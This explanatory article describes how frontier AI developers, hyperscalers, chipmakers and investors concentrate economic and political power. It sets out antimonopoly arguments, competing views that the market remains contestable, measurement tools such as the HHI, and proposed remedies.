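# Concentration of power among frontier AI developers and their investors, and how it is contested

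## Who builds, supplies and funds frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They depend on a small group of other companies for computing power, specialized chips and money, and several of those suppliers own shares in the developers they supply. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). OpenAI was reportedly raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Economists, regulators, campaigners and the companies themselves have long disagreed about whether this arrangement puts too much power in too few hands, and what governments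 should do if it does.

### The AI stack

An AI product is the end of a chain of inputs called the AI stack, and each step in the chain is a layer. Economists call a firm "upstream" if it supplies an input and "downstream" if it buys that input and sells nearer to the final user. The chain runs from the mines that produce metal for chips, furthest upstream, to the apps on people's phones, furthest downstream.

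Applications are the products people use, such as chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini), coding tools, and the AI features in search engines and office software. Many application companies don't train their own models. They pay a developer each time their product sends a request to the developer's model.

The model is a large neural network, and its parameters are the numerical settings that training produces. Besides the three developers already named, Meta and SpaceX train large models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI company xAI in early 2026. Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. In a paper in *Artificial Intelligence* that measures each layer of the stack, Akimitsu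 (2026) counted 164 frontier models released in 2025, including 79 from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones.

Training AI models and running them for customers both require data centers full of specialized chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this capacity from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those three hold 63 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, according to Akimitsu's figures. Developers sometimes also rent from each other. Anthropic's May 2026 funding announcement, available on the website of the Singaporean investment fund GIC, lists an agreement with SpaceX for chips in its Colossus data centers, alongside much larger agreements with Amazon and Google.

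The chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI are called accelerators. Nvidia is the leading designer, with about 86 percent of the market by analysts' estimates. AMD sells a competing line. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, with the chip company Broadcom. Deutscher notes that OpenAI has also worked with Broadcom, on a custom chip for running finished models. Amazon also has its own designs.

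Most of these designers have their chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Taiwan fabricates 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, by Akimitsu's figures, and TSMC alone does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working accelerator. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all of the fast memory that goes into the package. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers need to print the finest circuits. The supply chain also depends on electricity and refined minerals, where the dominant supplier is often a country rather than a company. China, for example, produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

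Several companies operate at more than one layer, which economists call vertical integration. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and puts them into its widely used search engine. Vertical integration can make a service cheaper and more coherent, but it can also make it hard for customers to leave once they have built their data, security procedures and staff skills around one company's products. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that counting models can mislead, because several competing models may run on the same cloud or the same make of chip.

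### The developers and their backers

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, a legal designation for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26 percent of the company after the 2025 reorganization and Microsoft held roughly 27 percent. Microsoft still held about 27 percent at the end of March 2026, according to a bubbles.town post that cites its quarterly filing. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has invested $64.6 billion and owns about 13 percent, as EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble*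 reported in November 2026. OpenAI is still private and plans to list its shares in 2027.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its final prospectus, the disclosure document required for a public share sale, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Neither stake carries voting rights. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock in a separate private sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC, and notes that five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

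Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so it has no outside investors of its own. Meta likewise funds its AI work largely from its other businesses. SpaceX sought money from the stock market. Its June 2026 prospectus put the offering at $75 billion and valued the company at $1.765 trillion, figures that *Anthropic IPO Preview* uses as a benchmark for later listings.

| Developer | Largest investors or owners | Main cloud | Main chip suppliers | Legal form |
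|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, OpenAI Foundation, SoftBank; also Amazon and Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon | Nvidia, Broadcom | Public benefit corporation, unlisted, under a nonprofit foundation |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | Amazon (primary), Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google with Broadcom, Nvidia | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Google | Google with Broadcom | Subsidiary of a listed company |
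| Meta | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Its own data centers | Nvidia | Listed company |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Its own data centers | Nvidia | Listed company since June 2026 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft train their own models while also financing and equipping OpenAI or Anthropic. The technology commentator M.G. Siegler calls such stakes hedges, because a company that falls behind with its own models still profits if the developer it has backed pulls ahead. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) concedes that none of the stakes is controlling, but says this is "undoubtedly only because that would actually raise red flags."

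### What "power" means

People who argue about these companies use "power" to mean at least four different things, and a company can have a lot of one and little of another.

A seller has power over prices and access when its customers or rivals need what it sells and cannot easily get it elsewhere. It can then charge more, dictate terms or refuse to deal. For example, many businesses buy Claude through an account they already hold with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Each of the three cloud companies also competes with Anthropic. Access can matter more than price, because a provider's terms of service may determine what research a customer can do with a model or when the provider can suspend an account. Marciniak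 calls it "private governance" when such private decisions settle socially significant matters that the people affected can hardly negotiate.

Power over capital is influence over which projects get money, at a scale few investors can match. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from three companies, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, OpenAI, 2026). Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing. Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that spends all or much of the money on the supplier's own products. The customer's spending can also be a significant share of the supplier's revenue. Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of its total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop,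 2026).

When most people in Washington discuss the AI industry's power, they mean its influence over laws and regulators. Companies seek this influence through lobbying, campaign money, expert advice and drafting bills. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026) reported that AI lobbying in the US capital reached a record $130 million in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet among the heavy spenders, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026 than ever before.

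Another form of power is the ability to reach a mass audience and shape how it discusses AI. When OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a long post on the future of the technology. He argued that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments. Business Today's story on the filing, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), carried that message to Indian readers in its headline.

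### How economists measure concentration

The standard yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take each firm's share of a market in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500, and one divided among hundreds of tiny firms scores close to zero. Because the shares are squared, large firms add disproportionately to the score. One firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add a total of 400.

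The index also shows how much a merger would increase concentration in a market. Suppose a firm with a 19 percent share buys one with 15 percent. Before the deal, the two firms contribute 19² + 15² = 361 + 225 = 586 points. Afterwards, the combined firm has 34 percent and contributes 34² = 1,156, so the HHI rises by 570. For any merger of two firms, the increase is twice the product of their shares (here 2 × 19 × 15), because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab.

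US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800, which is about the score of a market with five or six firms of equal size. They lowered the threshold in 2023 from the 2,500 they had set in 2010. Akimitsu measured HHIs across the AI stack ranging from about 1,150 for the use of frontier models to the maximum of 10,000 for ASML's machines.

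An HHI figure depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the market, and it does not show why the market is concentrated. A firm may have grown large by shutting out rivals or by making a better product. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who holds that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power.

### Other terms in the debate

Foreclosure occurs when a company uses its control over an input or a sales channel to shut rivals out of another market. For example, a cloud company could withhold scarce chips from a developer whose models compete with its own.

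Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers its regulation to serve itself. This can happen without bribery, for example when an agency depends on companies for technical knowledge, or when the largest firms welcome a costly rule because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

In the US, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal AI statute with a preemption clause could override a stricter law in California or New York, so a company that dislikes state rules may lobby for a weaker national law.

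A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including on advertising for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

### Four views of the problem

Advocates of breaking up dominant technology companies see a familiar monopoly problem. They argue that a few giants are extending their control of cloud computing and chips into AI, and that governments should use antitrust law to separate businesses that ought to compete.

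Defenders of the present market consider it contestable. They think rivals can enter and customers can leave, and that this threat restrains even the largest firms. They expect heavy regulation to protect incumbents more than it restrains them.

Another group doubts that frontier AI, given its cost, will ever have many developers, and thinks a small number may be easier to supervise. This group wants strict public rules for those few developers, and some members want pacing, the deliberate slowing or staging of more capable AI by law or by agreement among developers.

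Others warn that a company, government or small group that alone controlled AI far more capable than today's could use it to take power and keep it, and they count this among the technology's catastrophic risks.

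## The case for breaking up dominance

Many advocates of breaking up dominant technology companies want both antitrust cases and the kind of regulation long applied to railroads and electric utilities, because they think the economics of AI favor a few firms. Their position is often called the antimonopoly approach.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) contrast the crowded market for AI applications with the few companies that supply it. A startup with a new writing tool may have dozens of competitors, but most of them pay the same few model developers, which depend on the same clouds and chips. Such a supplier can raise its prices, give its own products better terms, copy a customer's product, or buy a potential rival while it is still small. Some of this has happened in related markets. TSMC prioritized Apple's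 orders over other customers' during chip shortages, and several software companies have complained that Amazon's cloud business copied their products. Investors may avoid startups in what venture capitalists call the "kill zone," where a dominant platform could easily copy them. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore argue that the right rules would encourage innovation, and reject the common claim that regulation slows it.

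The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, both research and advocacy groups, have campaigned for this view. AI Now's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that the public cannot hold the AI industry accountable without confronting the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

The view also has supporters on the right. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the second Trump administration, has since written that AI could raise "nearly every classic antitrust issue" at once (quoted in Bologa's *AI Antitrust*, 2026). One of her examples is a dominant cloud provider that favors its own AI products through pricing, bundling or better access to computing. While in office, she criticized large technology companies for invoking national security to oppose competition enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Antitrust Chief Wary of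 Looser Rules for AI* (2025). According to Hecht, Fjeld and Inam, she argued in one speech that the US should not copy China by backing monopolies.

Supporters of antitrust enforcement disagree about how much open models help. Slater said in September 2025 that a truly open model removes a significant barrier for startups (Bloomberg Law, *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says*, 2025). Narechania and Sitaraman are more doubtful, because a company using a free model still depends on a chip supplier and usually a cloud provider.

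### Why the economics favor a few firms

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, trace the tendency toward concentration to the cost of making a model. A developer pays for training before it has a single customer. It then pays a smaller fixed cost to adapt the model to each new use, and a low cost each time the model answers a request. If F is the fixed cost, q the number of users and c the cost of serving one user, then:

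average cost per user = F/q + c

Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a user costs $50 a year. A developer with 10 million users spends $150 per user in the first year, while one with 100 million users spends $60. Because of these economies of scale, the larger developer can profitably charge $100, a price at which the smaller one loses money. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because they can sell the same model for editing text, checking code and planning trips without training a new one for each.

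Fixed costs have also been rising fast. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If training costs grow faster than revenue, the market can support fewer developers over time. It would eventually become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. But demand for AI is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether costs or demand will grow faster.

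A newcomer also needs top researchers and data, and both are hard to get. Leading researchers prefer to work with plenty of computing power and other leading researchers, so a new company must pay a premium to hire them. Data has become harder to collect. By 2024, 79 percent of US news sites in one survey blocked OpenAI's web crawlers. But Google and Meta have large stores of data from their own services, including YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

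Success can then reinforce itself, because users generate data that helps improve a model, and a better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is real but modest, since user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can benefit more from extra data than leading ones if the value of additional data falls quickly enough as a firm accumulates it. Network effects, which helped a few social media companies dominate, are also weak here, because ChatGPT does not get much better for one person when a friend joins.

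They are more worried about AI that helps build AI. A developer with the best internal models can develop the next generation faster and widen its lead, unless further progress becomes harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help might leave competitors permanently behind.

A market can be fiercely competitive before a few firms come to dominate it. Many digital platform markets in the early 2000s attracted a rush of entrants, who lost money for years until a shake-out left one or a few dominant firms. Korinek and Vipra think AI could "tip" in the same way, but their evidence is mixed. When they circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

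Power can also become concentrated when a developer depends on a supplier that competes with it. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this leverage to "strangle" OpenAI, which has since added Amazon as a major supplier.

### How market power could hurt workers twice

The economists Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, ask what happens to a country whose businesses buy AI from a company with market power. Their answer comes from a theoretical model, with no estimate of what AI sellers charge today, so the assumptions matter:

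- A single foreign company supplies the AI, and its profits leave the country. The authors suggest this may also approximate a country where AI profits stay at home but reach few people.
- The economy has two sectors, and neither trades its output abroad. One can adopt AI. The other cannot, and employs both skilled and unskilled workers.
- Adoption is all or nothing. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs unskilled workers.
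- Displaced workers crowd into the other sector, where each additional worker adds less output, so their wages fall.
- The seller can charge a usage fee for each unit of output and an access fee for each firm.

Athey and Scott Morton compare welfare (real national income) with AI, marked 1, and without it, marked 0:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

The first term compares levels of m, the cost of producing one more unit in the adopting sector, and uses α, the share of household spending that goes to that sector. AI lowers this cost, but a high usage fee offsets much of the saving. The second term measures the loss of variety when the access fee, φ, discourages firms from entering. F is the fixed fee that each firm already pays at home, and σ measures how readily consumers switch between products. The last term compares levels of national income, Y, which shrinks as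 fees flow abroad.

If households spend half their income in the adopting sector (α = 0.5), σ is 3, and the access fee equals the existing fixed fee, the second term is (1/2)^0.25, or about 0.84. Reduced variety alone would then lower the country's welfare by about 16 percent, and AI would have to make up that loss through lower costs or higher income.

The "double harm" in Athey and Scott Morton's model falls on displaced workers. Their wages drop when AI arrives at a low price, and if that price later rises slightly, their wages stay low and they also pay more for the things AI helps produce. The small increase brings no jobs back, because firms in the model either use AI fully or not at all. In a standard economic model, the increase would help these workers, since employers would switch some work back to people. The double harm usually occurs in Athey and Scott Morton's model, but not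 always. If the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, a higher AI price can reduce the harm to unskilled workers or even benefit them.

The seller typically sets its fees close to the highest level at which firms still prefer AI to their old methods. If a government caps only one fee, the seller can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton therefore favor restraining both fees, along with policies that help displaced workers become productive elsewhere, for example in teaching or nursing. They also caution that reducing AI profits too much could weaken the incentive to innovate. The model assumes a single powerful seller, which fits poorly with the near-cost pricing that Korinek and Vipra described in 2024. It is better read as a warning about what could happen if competition faded.

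### AI agents as the next gateway

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a restaurant or buying groceries. In November 2026 the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned that a few companies could use such agents to extend their market and political power. Colville (2026) sets out the paper's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. All the major AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, and Colville thinks they want the agent to replace dozens of apps and websites as the one place where people shop, read news and deal with public services.

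When someone asks an agent to order running shoes, the agent picks the shop, and the customer may never see the alternatives. A shop that wants the sale depends on the company that owns the agent, much as it may already depend on Google's search results or Amazon's marketplace. That company could demand a high commission or steer orders toward businesses that pay for placement. It would also know a great deal about the customer, which could allow "surveillance pricing," the practice of setting each person's price from their personal data. If people also relied on the agent for news and public services, the company would have influence over what they learn about politics and their access to things they need.

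Google, Microsoft and Meta have a head start because they already own products that people use every day. Colville's article links Google's assistant to 29 of the company's products, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps and YouTube, and Microsoft's to 18. The developer of an independent agent would have to persuade people to install it, and the agent would then need access to email, calendars and payment systems that competitors control.

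Colville acknowledges that the danger is smaller if users can easily change agents, but there is little evidence on that yet because the consumer products are only months old. Agents might even weaken today's gatekeepers by disrupting or replacing search engines and social media as the main route to information, a possibility raised in KGI's *Agentic Information Future*. That would help little if the replacement were just as concentrated. France's competition authority has described how a market of competing chatbots could narrow into a gateway, in an advisory opinion that accuses no company of breaking the law (PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*).

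### Market power and political power

Antimonopoly advocates also worry that companies will use their profits to gain political power. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argued that a dominant company can use its money to gain political influence, then use that influence to win rules that protect its dominance, which brings in more money. He called this the "Medici vicious circle," after the banking family that ruled Florence.

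Narechania and Sitaraman apply similar reasoning to AI. They oppose a wait-and-see policy because it gives companies time to entrench themselves economically and politically, which makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. AI companies may also gain influence over the information voters see. Athey and Scott Morton add that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, could make AI profits harder to tax.

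Low prices do not settle the matter for antimonopoly advocates, who think a company can treat its customers well and still have more political influence than any private company should. That is a value judgment, but most of their other premises are empirical. They depend on whether the concentrated layers stay concentrated, whether training costs exceed revenue, whether customers can switch, and whether corporate money changes laws. Evidence that a company could abuse its position is weaker than evidence that it has. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves say it is not obvious that ASML, the sole maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has exploited its monopoly.

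### The proposed remedies

Most antimonopoly advocates want rules in place before harm occurs. An antitrust case usually deals with one company's past conduct and can take years, by which time a smaller rival may be gone. Narechania and Sitaraman add that US courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past 40 years. They would keep antitrust enforcement and also set standing rules for the whole industry.

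Structural separation is the most drastic of these remedies. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* offers several versions, including a ban on cloud companies developing foundation models (the large general-purpose models that most AI products are built on) and a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. The second would rule out deals like Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. Separation is meant to remove the motive for shutting out competitors, since a cloud company with no AI model of its own doesn't compete with AI developers.

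Separation could also eliminate the benefits of vertical integration, including lower prices when one company adds a single markup instead of two companies each adding one. Narechania and Sitaraman are uncertain whether separation would do more good than harm in chips and cloud computing, and would give the question to a regulator with the expertise and legal power to examine the companies' technical claims.

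Non-discrimination duties leave companies intact but require them to offer similar customers similar terms. They are meant to stop a developer from charging competing applications more than its own, or from letting favored customers use a new model first. OpenAI, for example, gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* calls for such neutrality rules. It notes that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already prohibits self-preferencing and discriminatory platform access, though the European Commission recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI services.

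Interoperability rules are meant to stop lock-in. If competing models accept requests in a common format, a business can change suppliers without rebuilding its software. Korinek and Vipra also discuss requiring companies to share data or research results, which would help smaller developers catch up. But sharing data can conflict with privacy law, and sharing research or model weights could spread dangerous capabilities.

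Limits on mergers and partnerships would stop large companies from buying potential rivals or binding them through exclusive agreements. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* calls for governments to block such mergers and break up existing exclusive agreements. Some deals achieve much the same result as a merger without a formal purchase. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI, including its founders, and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb weakened competitors unless regulators act first.

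Narechania and Sitaraman also propose that governments provide some AI resources themselves. A public option for computing, for instance, would give startups and researchers an alternative to the large cloud companies and put downward pressure on private prices.

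## The case that the market is still open

Defenders of the current AI market think any of its leaders could still be overtaken. They argue that developers compete fiercely, that big partnerships bring money and computing power to firms that lack them, and that early government intervention is more likely to entrench a monopoly than to prevent one. Law professors and economists use these arguments to oppose new antitrust measures, and some investors and officials make a related case against AI safety rules.

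### Competition through innovation

In the simplest economic models, firms sell similar products and compete on price. In dynamic competition, they compete through innovation. A firm wins customers with a better or entirely new product, and the main threat it faces is that another firm will make that product obsolete. Teece, an economist who helped develop the idea, describes it as an approach that prioritizes innovation over efficiency and the future over the present.

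A measure like the HHI can miss this kind of competition. If the leading firm always has 60 percent of sales, the HHI could be the same whether one firm leads for a decade or a new product displaces the leader every two years. Schrepel and Auer (2026) point out in *Special Issue*, their introduction to a collection of papers on measuring competition, that digital products change every few months, so today's market share may be a poor guide to next year's.

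The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp argues that market shares can shift abruptly in digital markets because many services are free, switching is easy, and people often use more than one. His *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products* (2026) cites the rise of TikTok in social media and of Grok and DeepSeek in AI. The European Commission is more worried, warning in its September 2026 guidelines on dominant firms that economies of scale, network effects and switching costs can produce "winner-takes-all" markets. But Hovenkamp's *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?* (2026) argues that most digital platforms linking two groups of users face competition.

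The best evidence for easy switching comes from consumer subscriptions. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card transactions from 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers for a year. Switching rises when a developer releases a major new model, and customers are highly sensitive to price. Egan and colleagues expect this to limit what providers can charge, unless the quality gap between models grows substantially. But only about 2.9 percent of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and nearly all of them were on plans costing $30 a month or less. A bank that has built its software around one company's cloud may find it much harder to switch.

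*Dominance in Motion* proposes that European authorities also consider a firm's R&D intensity, usually measured as research spending divided by revenue, when they decide whether it is dominant. A firm that must spend heavily on research to keep its position is under more pressure than one that can keep it without much effort. R&D intensity would supplement the usual evidence, and a firm that spends heavily could still be found dominant. In AI, though, heavy research spending can also keep newcomers out.

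### Barnett's reading of the partnerships

The law professor Jonathan Barnett applies this thinking to AI deals in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He examines the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and counts the AI investments and acquisitions that 13 large technology companies made from July 2019 to December 2025. The title refers to a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and Barnett thinks antitrust regulators are doing something similar.

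Barnett disputes the theory of "monopoly leverage," which holds that a company can use its dominance of one market to dominate a neighboring one. Scholars of the Chicago school, an influential tradition in antitrust economics, criticized the theory from the 1950s on. Suppose businesses will pay at most $100 for an AI service, competing developers supply the model for $40, and one company controls the cloud computing that the service needs. That company can already charge $60 for the computing. If it takes over the model business, the service still sells for $100 and the model still costs $40 to supply, so the company gains nothing.

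The theory does work in some circumstances, and Barnett accepts one example from the 1990s, when Microsoft gave away a web browser with Windows and made deals that kept Netscape's rival browser out of the main distribution channels. Netscape's browser threatened Windows itself, so Microsoft had a reason to shut it out even without extra profit from browsers. Barnett thinks such conduct harms competition only if it excludes a rival at least as efficient as the dominant firm.

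Barnett concludes that if Microsoft wanted to lock up OpenAI's technology through their partnership, it plainly failed. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, starting with $1 billion in 2019, and was at first its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft bid before OpenAI went elsewhere, and in October 2025 they dropped that too. OpenAI signed computing deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, licensed its chatbot to Apple, and sold products to businesses for less than Microsoft charged for competing ones. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for less than a year.

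He sees instead a division of labor in which OpenAI supplied researchers and ideas, and Microsoft supplied money and data centers. Training a leading model is so expensive and risky that ordinary venture capital funds might not have paid for it, and a company with no revenue could hardly sell shares to the public. Even DeepSeek, which reportedly built its chatbot for a few million dollars, had total development and infrastructure costs of about $500 million by later estimates. Microsoft's backing may also have increased competition by helping OpenAI overtake Google, whose researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots.

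Barnett's data show companies spreading their investments across AI firms. Alphabet invested in 136 AI companies over the period, but only two of them, Anthropic and AI21, developed general models. Most of the others made applications or tools, and no single firm is likely to dominate those crowded markets. Microsoft backed several of OpenAI's actual or potential competitors, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett and Siegler both argue that such investments can be hedges, but Barnett adds that a cloud company gains from a thriving AI industry even when some of the benefits go to its rivals.

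These portfolios look more diverse when measured by number of companies than by dollars invested. Barnett's list of Microsoft's larger deals includes a $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 that Microsoft made alone, and many funding rounds of a few hundred million dollars that it shared with others. He also says that no company is the only source of any component in the AI stack. That is true of the layers he lists, which begin with chip designers, but he leaves out ASML, the sole supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The looser terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI may also partly reflect the scrutiny that Barnett criticizes, because regulators in the US, the UK and the EU were already examining the partnership when Microsoft gave up its board observer in July 2024.

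Barnett also answers two common objections:

- **The market could tip toward one winner.** He replies that well-funded competitors are already present, that developers can specialize by industry or task, and that free open models can undercut paid ones. Google's Android is his precedent. Nokia's Symbian had 37 percent of the mobile operating system market in early 2009, soon after Android's release, and 4 percent five years later.
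- **Microsoft can bundle OpenAI's technology with Office.** He replies that a better product may hurt competitors without hurting competition, and that Google, Amazon and Apple can assemble bundles of their own. An independent developer without an office suite may find that less reassuring.

### Why acting early could backfire

Barnett concludes that there is little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage, though he calls his analysis "inherently tentative." He thinks regulators who block partnerships could create the monopoly they fear. Without money and computing power from large technology companies, he argues, some independent developers will never start or will grow more slowly, and model development will move inside the few companies that can pay for it themselves. He asks critics of the Microsoft deal to show how OpenAI could have entered the market as quickly without it. The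 only market failure he sees is weak copyright protection for the work that AI companies train on.

This argument is stronger against some antimonopoly proposals than others. A ban on chip designers investing in AI developers would cut off the kind of funding Barnett describes. A ban on cloud companies building their own models would not, since they could still finance independent developers. The need for such funding has also changed since Barnett wrote. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so the largest developers have alternatives that a new company lacks.

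The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank that lists Barnett's article among its own scholarship, has promoted his case against early intervention in *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*. But an ICLE white paper also acknowledges the opposite danger, that regulators may wait so long that anticompetitive conduct becomes entrenched. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* gives that danger more weight, because keeping a market open is far easier than reopening one. The two sides disagree partly because Barnett's supporters expect the next innovation to correct a missed monopoly, while their opponents doubt it will come in time.

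### How to tell whether the market is closing

If market share is a poor guide, regulators need something else to measure. Reiko Aoki, an economist at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, suggests a dashboard of six indicators. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, does not set out to defend the current market. She finds economies of scale and network effects at every level of the AI stack, and treats foreclosure and barriers to entry as serious concerns. Applied to AI, her indicators might work like this:

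| Indicator | Sign that the market is open | Sign that it is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Prices stay close to costs | Markups rise with no improvement in service |
| Entry and scaling | New developers win many customers | New developers stay small or sell out to incumbents |
| Innovation | Several companies make major advances | One company makes most of them |
| Market mobility | The leaders change | The same companies lead year after year |
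| Switching | Customers can move cheaply | Contracts, data or software tie them to one supplier |
| Access to strategic inputs | Rivals can buy chips and computing on similar terms | Suppliers refuse them or charge them more |

In Aoki's scheme, the weight of each indicator varies by technology and over time, so analysts can disagree about the same market. An analyst who focuses on how easily users can switch could call consumer chatbots competitive, while another could worry about the same products because of access to chips.

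Not everyone accepts stable market shares as evidence against an open market. As *Dynamic competition and antitrust* explains, members of the dynamic competition school think a leader can keep its share because it keeps winning innovation races. Taken too far, this view becomes hard to disprove, since both changing and stable shares would count as signs of competition. Shares are also difficult to measure. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, the volume of text that models process, downloads and web traffic, and finds it hard to get comparable data for the whole market. For instance, a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may generate no revenue for the developer.

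A sustained rise in prices would be more damaging to the case that the market is open, particularly if customers stayed because they had no alternative. Analysts would have to allow for quality, because a model that costs twice as much may do far more than twice the work. They would also need to track whether free services were getting worse, which Hovenkamp describes as a promising substitute for measuring price increases.

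The clearest evidence against an open market would be a supplier refusing computing or model access to an efficient rival. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports that every major model provider has a policy allowing it to cut off application developers that compete with it. These policies don't show that any provider has done so, but an application company has to plan for the possibility.

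### The political argument against safety rules

David Sacks makes a similar case against safety regulation. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits and let the government block the training or release of models. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He said its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially labs that sell a single family of models, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

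Complying with regulation, like training a model, has a fixed cost that large developers can bear more easily. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million spends half. This assumes the startup has to do the same paperwork. A law that covered only the largest developers would exempt the startup, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and customize.

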